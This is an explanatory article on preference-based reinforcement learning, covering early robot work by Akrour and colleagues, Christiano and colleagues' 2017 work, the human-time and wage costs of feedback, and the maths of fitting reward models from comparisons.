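# Learning a reinforcement learning objective from a human expert with as few interactions as possible

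## Training a controller when nobody can write down its goal

Preference-based reinforcement learning methods train a machine on tasks that people can judge but cannot put into a formula. A person compares two of the machine's attempts and says which is better, and a program fits a scoring function to the answers. The machine then trains against that function without the person and produces new attempts to compare. Researchers have used the approach on robots, on video games and, most visibly, on the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Human patience is usually more limited than computing time, so these methods are commonly measured by how many questions a person must answer before the behaviour is good enough.

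### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent (a robot, say, or a program that plays a game) acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, often with some randomness. The rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does is its policy; an engineer would call it a controller. One recorded run, with its states and actions in order, is a trajectory, or simply a behaviour. In the ordinary version of the problem somebody also supplies a reward function r, which scores each step. The agent's job is to find the policy with the highest return, the total reward it can expect over a run:

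J(π) = E[ r(s₀) + γ·r(s₁) + γ²·r(s₂) + … ]

Here π is the policy, s₀, s₁ and s₂ are successive states, and E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it arrives.

In the mountain car problem, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, a car has to get out of a steep valley. The state is the car's position and speed, and the actions are to drive forward, drive backward or do neither. *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011) uses a version in which each step gives a reward of −1 until the car is out, with no discounting, so runs of 70 and 300 steps have returns of −70 and −300. The car can only escape by rocking from one slope to the other to gain momentum. The reward doesn't specify this, but the agent learns to do it because rocking leads to a higher return. Reinforcement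 learning is appealing because the agent works out how to reach the goal, but someone still has to be able to write that goal down.

### Two tasks without a usable reward

*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) starts from swarm robotics, in which many small and possibly unreliable robots must complete a task together. The designer knows what the group should achieve, but each robot acts on its own sensors, and a reward function for training it would have to score what that one robot does. The task resembles designing an ant's behaviour so that the colony does a given job. Showing the robots what to do is hardly easier, because a person cannot readily play the part of one robot in a swarm and usually does not know what that robot should do.

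Later work has narrowed this claim. *Show me what you want* (2023), on designing swarms from demonstrations, lists earlier teams that learned collective behaviour from particle simulations, pre-programmed robots and video. But in those cases, someone already had an example of the group behaviour to copy.

Chemotherapy is difficult for another reason, which is that its effects can be measured but there is no defensible way to combine the measurements into a single score. *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012) uses a simulated treatment from Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng (2009). The state consists of the tumour's size and the drug's toxicity to the patient, and the action is a monthly dose between 0 and 1. A full dose directly reduces tumour size by 0.6 and raises toxicity by 0.6, but tumour size and toxicity also increase each other. The risk of death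 rises with both. To run ordinary reinforcement learning on this model, Zhao's team had to choose four thresholds and eight scores, and they gave a patient's death a reward of −60.

The value −60 sets how much tumour shrinkage makes up for one death, and nothing in medicine determines that amount. Minus infinity, the obvious way to express that no amount is enough, breaks the standard algorithms. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that Zhao's team noticed its choice of numbers strongly influenced the results. *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning, Tumor Growth Modeling* (2025) still relies on such numbers. Its reward is −d/400 + (c − 5h)/100,000, where d is the radiation dose in gray, c the number of cancer cells killed and h the number of healthy cells killed. Killing one healthy cell therefore cancels the reward for killing five cancer cells,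 and each gray of radiation cancels the reward for killing 250.

Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores with comparisons. A treatment that the patient survives ranks above one that the patient does not. If the patient survives both, the better treatment is the one with lower peak toxicity and a smaller final tumour. When one treatment wins on toxicity and the other on tumour size, the pair is left unranked, which the algorithm allows. On 200 new simulated patients, the resulting policy ranked ahead of every fixed dose on survival. No doctor took part, since a program applied the rule to simulated outcomes. The result is therefore evidence that a learner can manage without the −60 score, but it does not show how easily clinicians would make such comparisons.

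### What each method asks of the expert

The person who judges the behaviour is the expert, though the word promises too much. All the method needs is somebody who knows good behaviour on sight. Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, put the alternatives in order, from the most demanding to the least:

1. **Score every state.** This is ordinary reinforcement learning with direct reward design. The expert writes a function that covers any situation the agent may meet.
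2. **Demonstrate the task.** The expert performs it well, or nearly so. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program then looks for a reward function under which the demonstration beats every policy the agent has found so far.
3. **Correct the agent's attempt.** The agent proposes a trajectory and the expert improves it.
4. **Rank two attempts.** The expert watches both and says which is better.

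An agent that learns only from rankings has to do more of the work than one that starts from a demonstrated solution. It has to produce every behaviour the expert will see, and each answer gives it a single bit of information. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) compared the two approaches on two simulated problems, the mountain car and a version of the cancer treatment. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in seven rounds on the first and two on the second, and learning from rankings took about 15 rounds to match it on each.

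The experts in that comparison were programs that answered in place of a person. For the cancer problem, the program preferred whichever treatment ended with the smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. This is again a hand-written formula, and it weights the two equally. It makes a convenient benchmark, but it leaves out what made the cancer case interesting, which is the difficulty of deciding how to weigh tumour size against toxicity.

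Besides being easy, ranking uses only behaviour that the robot can produce, since the robot has already produced it. A person may demonstrate a movement that the robot cannot make because their bodies differ. But ranking still requires people who will sit through long behaviours and judge them reliably. Akrour and colleagues expected trouble at the start of a run, when all the attempts look equally hopeless, and at the end, when the attempts are so close in quality that people easily make mistakes.

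### The loop

The Paris group called its method preference-based policy learning. Their 2011 paper counts four steps and has the expert place each new behaviour among all the earlier ones. In 2012 Akrour and colleagues folded these into three and asked only for a comparison with the best behaviour so far:

1. **Show.** The agent runs its candidate policy while the expert watches.
2. **Rank.** The expert says whether this behaviour beats the best one so far.
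3. **Refit and self-train.** The agent refits its learned objective to all the answers, trains against it alone, and picks the next candidate.

The third step takes the most work. In one of the 2011 experiments, a simulated robot with eight infrared sensors and two motors had to cross a maze. Its policy was a small neural network. A program sorted the robot's sensor and motor readings into kinds of situation as they came in, and described each run by the share of time the robot spent in each kind. The learned objective was a weighted sum of these shares, with weights fitted to the expert's rankings.

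During self-training, the program then made random changes to the best policy, seven variants at a time for ten rounds, and ran every variant in the maze. It scored each one by the learned objective plus a bonus for being unlike anything the expert had seen. The learned objective gives no weight to situations that have never come up in a ranked behaviour, so without the bonus, exploring them would earn no reward. The program showed the expert the variant with the best score, and the loop began again.

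The first round needs two behaviours to compare, and random networks mostly produce dull ones. The program therefore chose one random policy that encountered a wide range of situations and a second that was as different from it as possible. Choosing the first pair this way made little difference after the first few rounds.

In the maze experiment, the expert was again a program, which picked the run that came closer to the target or reached it sooner. The robot reached the target after showing the expert 39 behaviours on average. When Akrour and colleagues removed the learned objective and used the expert's preferences to guide the search directly, it took 140. The learned objective reduces the number of questions because it filters out poor variants before the expert has to compare them.

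### Two budgets

The maze robot ran 70 variants for 2,000 steps each between one question and the next, or 140,000 steps. Over 39 questions, that comes to roughly five million steps. A method of this kind requires both steps in the environment and questions to the person. In most writing on reinforcement learning, "sample efficiency" concerns the steps. Akrour and colleagues used "expert sample complexity" for the amount of information the expert has to supply.

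*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) shows the same split on a larger scale. One of its agents learned to keep level with other cars in the racing game Enduro from about 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play. Without a learned objective, a person would have to reward the agent directly throughout training, which can take hundreds or thousands of hours for systems of this type.

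Whether the number of questions or the number of steps is the tighter limit depends on the setting. Steps in a simulator take very little time, but on a physical robot, 70 full runs between questions take a long time and wear out motors. The 2011 paper proposed a way to learn without a simulator, but its experiments used one for reproducibility, so those five million steps caused no wear on hardware.

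### What the answers are for

For Akrour and colleagues, the goal is a competent policy, and an accurate model of the expert's preferences is only a means to it. They therefore rejected the approach of first learning the preferences accurately and then acting on them. Questions that improve the model without improving the policy waste the expert's time.

Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh had already tested the idea on people in *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (2007). Their tool helped computer artists set the look of a material, which depends on parameters that interact in ways few artists can predict. It showed two images and the user picked one. Five people searched for a target image among 38 materials, with 50 trials for each way of choosing what to show. When the tool chose images likely to improve on the best so far, users needed 8.6 clicks on average. When it chose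 the images for which its model's predictions were least certain, a strategy suited to learning the whole of a user's taste, they needed 17.9. That was hardly better than the 18.4 they needed when the images were spread across the range of possibilities.

The reward model only needs to be accurate about behaviour the agent will actually produce, but that behaviour keeps changing as the agent trains. Christiano and colleagues tried asking all the questions at the start of training. In the table-tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, which led to extremely long rallies. This is a strong argument for asking questions throughout training instead of only at the start.

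### From image design to language models

Brochu's image tool was the earliest system of this type that Akrour and colleagues knew of as of 2014. The Paris group applied the approach to robot controllers in 2011, using rankings of whole behaviours. At the same conference, Cheng and colleagues presented work that used rankings of single actions. The Paris group added a more careful rule for choosing candidates in 2012. In 2013 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, tested the method on a physical e-puck, a small wheeled robot. A year later the group trained a Nao, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall, to reach a target posture in 10 to 24 interactions. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, kept the basic approach in 2017 but used deep neural networks for both the policy and the learned objective, and showed people clips of one or two seconds instead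 of whole runs. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. OpenAI then applied the method to text, first to continue and summarise passages and later to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will rank highly. Developers have also used this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude.

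## What one interaction costs and how to count it

Suppose a simulated robot needs a million steps of practice and a person spends one second scoring each step. The scoring takes about 278 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work. If the person instead compares 700 pairs of short clips, at four seconds a pair, the job takes about 47 minutes. The comparison figures are realistic, since Christiano and colleagues used 700 human comparisons on each of their simulated robot tasks, and their contractors averaged three to five seconds per comparison. Their Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, which would take a person about seven years of full-time work to score at one second per step.

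The person has little work to do because they see only a small part of the training. According to *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the same work, the robot that learned to do backflips practised for about 70 hours of simulated time. Each of the 900 comparisons used two 1.5-second clips, so the person watched at most 45 minutes of the practice, or about 1 percent. Since human time is the scarcer resource, researchers rate these methods by how much work the person must do, but they measure that work in different ways, which can rank the same methods differently.

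### Questions, bits and minutes

The simplest measure is the number of questions. It makes the early robot experiments look far more economical than the later ones:

| Task | Questions | What the expert judged | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, 2012 | about 15 | runs of up to 1,000 steps | a program |
| Bicycle riding, 2014 | about 15 | runs of up to 30,000 steps | a program |
| Backflip, 2017 | 900 | pairs of 1.5-second clips | the researchers, in under an hour |
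| Atari games, 2017 | 5,500 | pairs of 1.7-second clips | contractors, in about five hours |

Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times more comparisons than the 2012 and 2014 papers but used less than ten times as much human time. If so, a question in the earlier papers must have taken more than ten times as long to answer on average, or more than 40 seconds if a pair of clips takes four. This is plausible because the earlier methods showed whole runs instead of clips.

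The bicycle task shows that the same number of interactions can take very different amounts of a person's time. Akrour and colleagues observed that the bicycle tended either to fall over within 300 steps or to stay upright to the end of the run. At 40 steps a second, the fastest rate in the 2017 robot clips, a person could watch fifteen early falls in under two minutes, while fifteen complete rides would take about three hours. Nobody watched these runs, because programs gave the answers in all of the 2012 experiments and in at least three of the four in 2014. The human time for the earlier work in the comparison is therefore an estimate.

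Some researchers, including Akrour and colleagues and OpenAI, count bits instead, with one bit for each answer. The unit is useful in theory, where it helps to establish how few answers could ever be enough. But one bit is the most that a yes-or-no answer can carry. If the expert says yes with probability p, the average answer carries

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when both answers are equally likely and 0.47 when one of them has a probability of 90 percent. A question with a predictable answer takes up as much of the person's time as any other, but it teaches the program less. The formula also has a blind spot: somebody who answers by tossing a coin gets full marks, though the answers contain nothing about the task.

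Minutes are closer to what an employer pays for, but counting only the minutes spent answering leaves out part of the work. The 2017 contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They could reply "can't tell", which took time but added nothing to the data, and they had to wait if the server ran out of clips. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, includes unpaid training and waiting for work among the workers' complaints.

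Two tasks that take the same time can also differ in how tiring they are. Akrour and colleagues designed their 2014 method so that the user compares each new run with a memory of the best earlier one, partly to reduce mental fatigue. This halves the viewing time, but the comparison then depends on how well the user remembers a run that may be many rounds old.

### How long a clip should be

Shortening the clips saves time only up to a point. Christiano and colleagues found that the time per answer grew roughly linearly with length for longer clips, but people needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short one. They tried to use the shortest clips for which the relationship was still roughly linear.

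They also found that longer clips were more helpful per clip but less helpful per frame. A longer clip gives the person more context and more behaviour to react to, but the person still gives only one answer, which the program has to spread over more frames with no information about which ones mattered. This problem is worst for whole runs. Akrour and colleagues noted that a user who rejects a long run usually objects to only one or a few parts of it. They suggested that a future system might ask which part, for example whether the user disliked the robot's dancing or its running.

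At the opposite extreme, an agent that learned from comparisons of single frames did much worse on the simulated robot tasks than one that learned from the same number of clip comparisons. Christiano's team judged that it would have needed significantly more comparisons to catch up. Since people compare short clips nearly as fast as single frames, those extra comparisons would have taken a lot of time.

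A short clip is also useful only if something relevant happens in it. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had earlier kept clips short by starting the agent in situations likely to be interesting, but Akrour and colleagues pointed out that this requires knowing a good deal about the task beforehand. The 2017 team took its clips from ordinary training and told contractors to judge only what they could see, ignoring how the agent had got there. This worked on most tasks, but in the game Qbert the agent that learned from human answers never got past the first level. The team suspected that short clips of the game were too confusing to judge.

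### What the labour costs

Christiano and colleagues also estimated the cost in dollars. Training one Atari agent took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics processor and cost about $25. The 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. They inferred that further reductions in the number of comparisons were already bringing diminishing returns. Halving that number would save $18 of the $61 total, so a method of choosing comparisons that achieved this would cost more than it saved if it needed one more day of computing.

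This inference depends heavily on the wage. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a summary of 3,262 advertised rates by the job board AITraining.jobs, put the median rate for AI training work at $50 an hour on December 5, 2026. Five hours at that rate cost $250, ten times the 2017 computing bill. Specialists cost more, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, gives advertised rates of $170 an hour for condensed matter physicists and up to $400 for civil rights attorneys. Five hours at the top rate cost $2,000.

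Even within one field, pay depends on who is hiring. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* shows a median advertised rate of $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another for roles in law, medicine and finance open to US residents. Actual earnings may differ. These rates matter for tasks where only a trained person can tell good behaviour from bad, which excludes simple games like Pong.

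Specialists are also unlikely to answer in four seconds. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang examined SkyRL-SQL, a language model trained to turn plain-language questions into database queries. Training it took $360 of computing and 600 high-quality annotations, which they priced at about $100 each, or $60,000 in total. A four-second comparison at $50 an hour costs less than six cents. Each annotation or comparison counts as one label, so saving 100 labels can be worth $6 or $10,000, depending on which kind they are.

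The $100 is an assumption, but Zhu and Kang point out that even if it were ten times too high, labour would still cost about 17 times as much as computing. For the industry as a whole, they estimate that spending on data labelling in 2024 was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training the leading models. That ratio probably overstates the importance of labour, because it compares the revenue of labelling companies with the cost of final training runs and leaves out earlier experiments and the construction of data centres.

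The 2017 inference is therefore sound for tasks that anyone can judge at a glance and that run in a cheap simulator. It fails when only a scarce specialist can answer the questions. It also fails when a household robot has to learn its owner's preferences, because the owner is not paid and no contractor can answer in the owner's place. An owner may put up with two dozen questions but is unlikely to give up five hours, whatever the price of computing.

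Some of the 2017 answers came from highly paid people too. The researchers judged the backflips themselves, which took them less than an hour. OpenAI reported that writing a reward function for the same trick took two hours and produced a less elegant flip. Both tasks used the same people's time, so wages don't affect the comparison.

### Mental effort and who starts the feedback

Few robot studies measure how hard the person has to work. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, searched the Scopus database for papers from 2020 to 2025 on robots that learn from human feedback. They screened 199 records and kept 20. All 20 studies had real participants and measured both the robot and the person. Eight reported how many pieces of feedback people gave. Five measured mental workload, typically with NASA-TLX,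 a standard questionnaire that people fill in after a task. The review cites only one for the time spent on each question. Ten of the studies had fewer than 25 participants.

The same team then ran an experiment in virtual reality. Participants sorted crates by colour at a workstation in a simulated workshop, while a humanoid robot brought new crates and carried off sorted ones. The robot's path crossed those of two other robots. Participants pressed thumbs up or thumbs down to judge whether the humanoid robot had kept enough distance from others. For one group, the question appeared after every third crate the robot delivered to the conveyor belt. The other group could open it whenever they liked.

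Forty-eight people from the researchers' institute in Germany completed a session of up to 15 minutes. The team excluded four who had given no feedback, which left 21 in the prompted group and 23 in the unprompted group. Prompted participants answered 9.2 times on average, and unprompted participants 5.2 times. The team found no credible difference between the groups in mental workload or in the time spent on each answer, and concluded that prompting yields more data without extra effort.

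That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The 95 percent interval for the difference in workload ran from −0.78 to 0.48 on a normalised scale, so there could be a real difference in either direction. The prompts were also rare. There were nine in a quarter of an hour, or about one every 100 seconds, whereas the 2017 contractors answered a question every few seconds. Prompting may be exhausting at that faster rate even if it is harmless at the slower one.

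The prompted answers were also less informative. Prompted participants pressed thumbs up 93 percent of the time, against 78 percent for those who answered voluntarily. The voluntary answers matched much better how safe people later said they had felt. The formula for bits gives about 0.37 bits for each prompted answer and 0.76 for each voluntary one, or roughly 3.4 bits per person against 4.0. In this crude calculation from group averages, prompting produced slightly less information despite producing 76 percent more answers.

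Coroiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the run of approving answers. The prompt appeared just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so its distance was literally always sufficient. The robot did not learn from any of the answers, so it is unknown which set would have trained it better.

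The drawback of leaving the timing to the person is that they have to keep watching. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) studies experts who supervise an agent and take over when it makes a mistake. In trials with human experts, the expert sometimes failed to react in time, or saw a mistake developing and waited to find out whether the agent would recover. In some cases the expert took control too late to prevent a crash. The researchers expect such delays to grow as the agent improves, because people trust it more and pay less attention.

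### Experts that never tire

Most preference-learning research in robotics avoids these difficulties by using a simulated expert, a program that answers from the known reward. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the cost of human answers. With a simulated expert, researchers can average results over dozens of runs, but they don't capture a person's delays, inconsistent answers or declining attention.

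Human experts behave differently from simulated ones. *Interactive Robot Education* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag) lists loss of interest, as well as mistakes, among the reasons for unreliable answers. Fatigue has long been a known problem in interactive evolution, an older technique in which a person rates every candidate design. People also change their minds about what they want, sometimes because of what the agent has just shown them. If a method needs 1,000 answers from a simulated expert, a real one may give up or start answering carelessly well before the end.

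Researchers can program a simulated expert to make mistakes, but a fixed error rate is too simple because the number of mistakes depends partly on the method under test. In a 2014 experiment, Akrour and colleagues had an agent learn to move around a small grid, with a simulated user who was more likely to err when two behaviours were close in value. When the learning program overestimated how error-prone the user was, it learned more slowly and kept showing poor behaviours that were hard to tell apart, so the user made more mistakes. The simulation did not include users getting worse through boredom, since the setting that controlled the user's competence stayed the same throughout a run.

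Perfect answers can also make learning harder. If a program always picks the behaviour with the higher return, its answers show which behaviour is better but not by how much. People hesitate and contradict themselves more often when the options are close, so their inconsistency gives information about the size of the difference. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that a simulated expert without noise can be bad for learning true preferences for this reason. An interaction count from a simulated expert may therefore be too high as well as too low.

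Christiano and colleagues compared human experts with a program that simulates one. On the simulated robot tasks, human answers were between half as efficient and just as efficient as the program's, so 700 human answers were worth 350 to 700 of the program's. On most of the Atari games, people did about as well as the program or slightly worse, and their 5,500 answers were often worth about 3,300 of the program's, or 40 percent fewer. The team suggested that the gap might come from errors, disagreement between contractors who worked on the same run, or uneven working hours, which could bunch the answers around a few kinds of situation. On one robot task, progress was irregular because a single contractor departed from the usual schedule.

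Feedback from people worked better than feedback from the program on two tasks. Contractors were told to prefer clips in which Ant, a four-legged robot, stood upright, and this guided the learning better than the true reward did. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car, while the program rewarded only what the game scored.

A factor of two is a reasonable allowance when converting simulated counts into human ones for tasks like these, but the evidence for it is thin. Each human result comes from a single run, while the simulated results are averages of three or five, and one of the researchers supplied the answers for two of the eight robot tasks. The contractors also worked from criteria that somebody else had written. For example, they had to prefer the clip in which the one-legged robot moved further to the right, and use its height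 to break ties. A person who has to decide what they want while watching the robot will probably be slower and less consistent, and there is no true reward from which to build a simulated expert for comparison.

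## Turning the expert's answers into an objective

Each of the expert's answers compares two runs, but the agent trains on thousands of others the expert will never see. The program therefore has to turn the answers into a function that can score any run. How accurate that function is after a few dozen answers depends on how the program describes a run and what it assumes about the expert's mistakes.

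### Why the objective scores behaviour

A policy is often a neural network, which is in effect a list of numbers called weights. In 2012 Akrour and colleagues used networks with 37 weights for the mountain car and 397 for the cancer treatment. An objective defined directly on the weights would let the program score a policy without running it, but the group's 2011 experiments had suggested that such objectives don't work well.

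The expert judges behaviour, but a small change in a network's weights can change behaviour completely. If the change makes a robot turn right at an obstacle instead of left, the robot may spend the rest of the run in another part of the maze. In that case, the expert's opinion of one network is no guide to a network with almost the same weights. Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their connections, alters the list of weights but not the behaviour.

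The program therefore searches among weights but scores the behaviour they produce. It must run each policy, in a simulator or on the robot, to find out what the policy does. Working backwards from a desired behaviour to the weights that would produce it is known to be hard.

### Features from the robot's own readings

As in the maze experiment, the group's 2012 method APRIL describes a run by the share of time the robot spends in each kind of situation. Each kind is a cluster of sensor and motor readings, found with a simple clustering method called ε-means. The method treats the readings at each step as a list of numbers and compares each new list with the clusters found so far. If the list is within a distance ε of an existing cluster, it joins that cluster, and otherwise it starts a new one. A cluster might correspond to having a wall close on the left while both motors run forward.

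A run of 2,000 steps, with 1,600 in one cluster and 400 in another, becomes (0.8, 0.2). If a later run adds a third cluster, the old run becomes (0.8, 0.2, 0), so the expert's earlier answers remain usable. Nobody needs to know anything about the task to compute these behaviour features. The learned objective, or utility, is a weighted sum of them:

U(y) = w·y = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

Here y is the list of time shares and w is the list of feature weights, which are separate from the policy network's weights. The program must learn one weight per feature from the expert's answers, and it can choose the number of features regardless of the policy network's size.

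Time shares leave out the order of events. A run from the charger to the door can have the same shares as a run from the door to the charger. The shares also leave out which situations lie next to each other. In the mountain car problem, the run stops as soon as the car leaves the valley, so the goal never appears among the features. A designer who knows the task could often choose better features by hand.

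### The maximum-margin fit

Suppose that behaviour A has features (0.8, 0.2), behaviour B has features (0.3, 0.7), and the expert prefers B. A utility that agrees must satisfy

0.3w₁ + 0.7w₂ > 0.8w₁ + 0.2w₂

which simplifies to w₂ > w₁. The weights (1, 2) meet this condition and give A a utility of 1.2 and B a utility of 1.7. So do (0, 1), (−3, 5) and infinitely many others, and the program needs a rule for choosing among them.

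Akrour and colleagues used a ranking version of the support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes of data. It solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C·(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + …)

subject to w·(bᵢ − aᵢ) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every answer i

Here bᵢ stands for the features of the behaviour the expert preferred in answer i, aᵢ for those of the behaviour the expert rejected, and ‖w‖ for the length of the weight vector. The preferred behaviour should score at least 1 more than the rejected one. Any weights that rank the pair correctly would meet this target if scaled up enough, so the program looks for the shortest weights that meet it. This is equivalent to making the smallest gap in score between preferred and rejected behaviours as large as possible for weights of a given length. The slack ξᵢ allows an answer to miss the target, with a penalty of C per unit. The 2012 experiments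 set C to 100, which penalises misses heavily.

For the single answer that B beats A, the solution is (−1, 1). A then scores −0.6 and B scores 0.4, a gap of exactly 1. These weights rank every possible behaviour the same way as (1, 2). Time shares always add up to 1, so adding the same amount to both weights raises every score equally. With two features, one answer therefore determines the whole ranking, but with twenty it determines very little, and many quite different sets of weights fit the answers equally well. The support vector machine returns one of these sets without indicating how far to trust it.

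### A distribution over utilities

In 2014 Akrour and colleagues kept all the candidates instead. Their program holds a probability distribution over every weight vector of length 1, and treats all of them as equally likely at the start. It then applies Bayes' rule. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of each candidate w by the chance that a person with that utility would have given that answer:

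p(w | answers) ∝ P(b₁ beats a₁ | w) × P(b₂ beats a₂ | w) × …

The estimated utility of a behaviour is its average utility over this distribution. Because the utilities are linear, the program can compute the average weight vector once and multiply it by each behaviour's features.

With two features, the candidates form a circle. If the expert never makes mistakes, the answer that B beats A eliminates the half of the circle where w₁ is larger than w₂. The average of the remaining half is about (−0.45, 0.45), which points the same way as the maximum-margin solution. The two directions match less closely as the number of features grows. In 2012 the group used the maximum-margin solution in place of the average because it took less computation, and found that the approximation got gradually worse between 10 and 100 dimensions.

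The 2007 image-design tool also kept a distribution, but over curved functions instead of weighted sums, using a technique called a Gaussian process. Curved functions can capture a preference for the middle of a range, which a weighted sum cannot. They also have more settings to tune, and Akrour and colleagues cite a later report by the tool's developers that a few answers are not enough to tune them accurately.

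### A neural network and the Bradley-Terry model

Christiano and colleagues did without predefined behaviour features. Their reward network takes an observation and an action and returns a reward for that step. In the Atari games it takes the last four observations. The score R of a clip is the sum of its rewards, and the chance that a person prefers clip B to clip A is

P(B beats A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

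This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Like the Elo system in chess, it uses only the difference between two scores to predict how often one side will beat the other. If clips A and B score 1.2 and 1.7, the difference is 0.5 and the model gives B a 62 percent chance of being preferred.

Training makes these predictions match the answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −Σ [μ_A·log P(A beats B) + μ_B·log P(B beats A)]

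The sum runs over all answers. If the person chose B, μ_B is 1 and μ_A is 0. If the person called the clips equally good, μ_A and μ_B are both ½. When the predicted probability that the person chooses B is 62 percent, an answer of B adds 0.47 to the loss and an answer of A adds 0.97.

A single answer in favour of B would push the two scores apart without limit, since a wider gap always lowers the loss. Disagreement stops this. If people choose B in 62 of 100 comparisons, the loss is lowest when the gap is about 0.5.

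A large network can also memorise a few hundred answers. To limit this, Christiano's team held back about 37 percent of the answers to check each network and penalised large weights. They adjusted the penalty to keep the loss on the held-back answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. They also averaged several networks and used the differences between their predictions to help pick the next queries.

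When a program supplied the feedback on the simulated robot tasks, networks fitted to comparisons worked much better than networks fitted to each clip's true total reward, even though exact scores contain more information. This was probably because the totals varied so much in scale. On the Atari games, neither approach was consistently better.

Ordinary network training, like the support vector machine, produces a single best guess. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) adds a probability distribution over the weights of the network's last layer after training and keeps the other weights fixed. The last layer has about 512 weights in the paper's language-model experiment. The distribution is a bell curve centred on the trained weights, and it is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply.

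In a ten-dimensional comparison on a standard test function, with no people involved, a Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the hybrid completed all 4,000. That advantage matters for tasks like the Atari games, which used thousands of answers, but not for a household robot whose owner answers two dozen questions. The robot has too few answers for the number of things it has to learn, which favours a weighted sum of a few good features.

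### What the program assumes about mistakes

The Bradley-Terry model also models human error. The chance of a wrong answer is 50 percent when two behaviours are equally good, and it shrinks smoothly as the difference in quality grows. A common alternative replaces the exponentials with the bell curve and behaves almost identically.

Akrour and colleagues chose a different shape, which they call the ridge model. Let z be the utility of B minus the utility of A, and let δ be a threshold:

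P(B beats A) = 0 if z < −δ, (δ + z)/2δ if z is between −δ and δ, and 1 if z > δ

With a threshold of 1, the gap of 0.5 in the example gives B a 75 percent chance. The threshold is easy to interpret because it is the gap beyond which the expert is assumed never to err, but this assumption also makes the model brittle. If the expert errs once on a pair with a wider gap, the expert's true utility gets a probability of zero, and no later answer can raise it.

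To soften this, the program assumes that δ varies from one answer to the next and can be anything from 0 to a maximum M. Averaging over those values gives, for gaps up to M,

P(B beats A) = ½ + (z/2M)·(1 + ln(M/|z|))

If M is 1, B's chance in the example rises to 92 percent. For someone with the weights reversed, (2, 1), it would be 8 percent. The answer that B beats A therefore multiplies the odds of (1, 2) over (2, 1) by twelve, but it doesn't rule out (2, 1). (The real program would first scale both vectors to length 1.) A varying threshold also suits users who change their minds and runs in which several people take turns answering.

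People sometimes press the wrong key or look away, however different the two behaviours are. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10 percent of answers are random. Half of these are right by luck, so the assumed error rate never falls below 5 percent. The predicted chance that the expert prefers a given behaviour becomes 0.9 times the Bradley-Terry value plus 0.05. This limits how much a single slip can add to the loss. An answer that contradicts a predicted reward gap of 10 adds about 10 to the plain Bradley-Terry loss, but only about 3 with the random answers included.

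The table shows the chance, in percent, that each model gives to the better behaviour:

| Gap in utility | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry with 10 percent random answers | Ridge, threshold 1 | Ridge, threshold varying from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62 | 61 | 75 | 92 |
| 1 | 73 | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 88 | 84 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 99 | 94 | 100 | 100 |

The shapes matter more than the individual numbers, which depend on the scale of the utilities. Multiplying all the weights by 4 would raise the first Bradley-Terry figure from 62 to 88 without changing the ranking of any behaviour.

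### Expecting mistakes can cause them

Akrour and colleagues used the ridge model in a grid experiment and found that overestimating the simulated user's tendency to make mistakes caused it to make more of them. On a grid of 25 cells, the agent could move up, down, left or right or stay where it was, and half of its moves failed. A run lasted 300 steps, and the features were the shares of time spent in each cell. The simulated user had a maximum threshold M of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, with higher values meaning more mistakes. The program was given either the correct value of M or a higher one. The results are averages of 21 runs.

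The agent took about 30 interactions to reach the target behaviour. The group considered this slow and attributed it to features that did not represent which cells were neighbours. The user's real competence had the largest effect on performance, followed by the program's estimate of that competence. The extra mistakes occurred regardless of the user's real competence.

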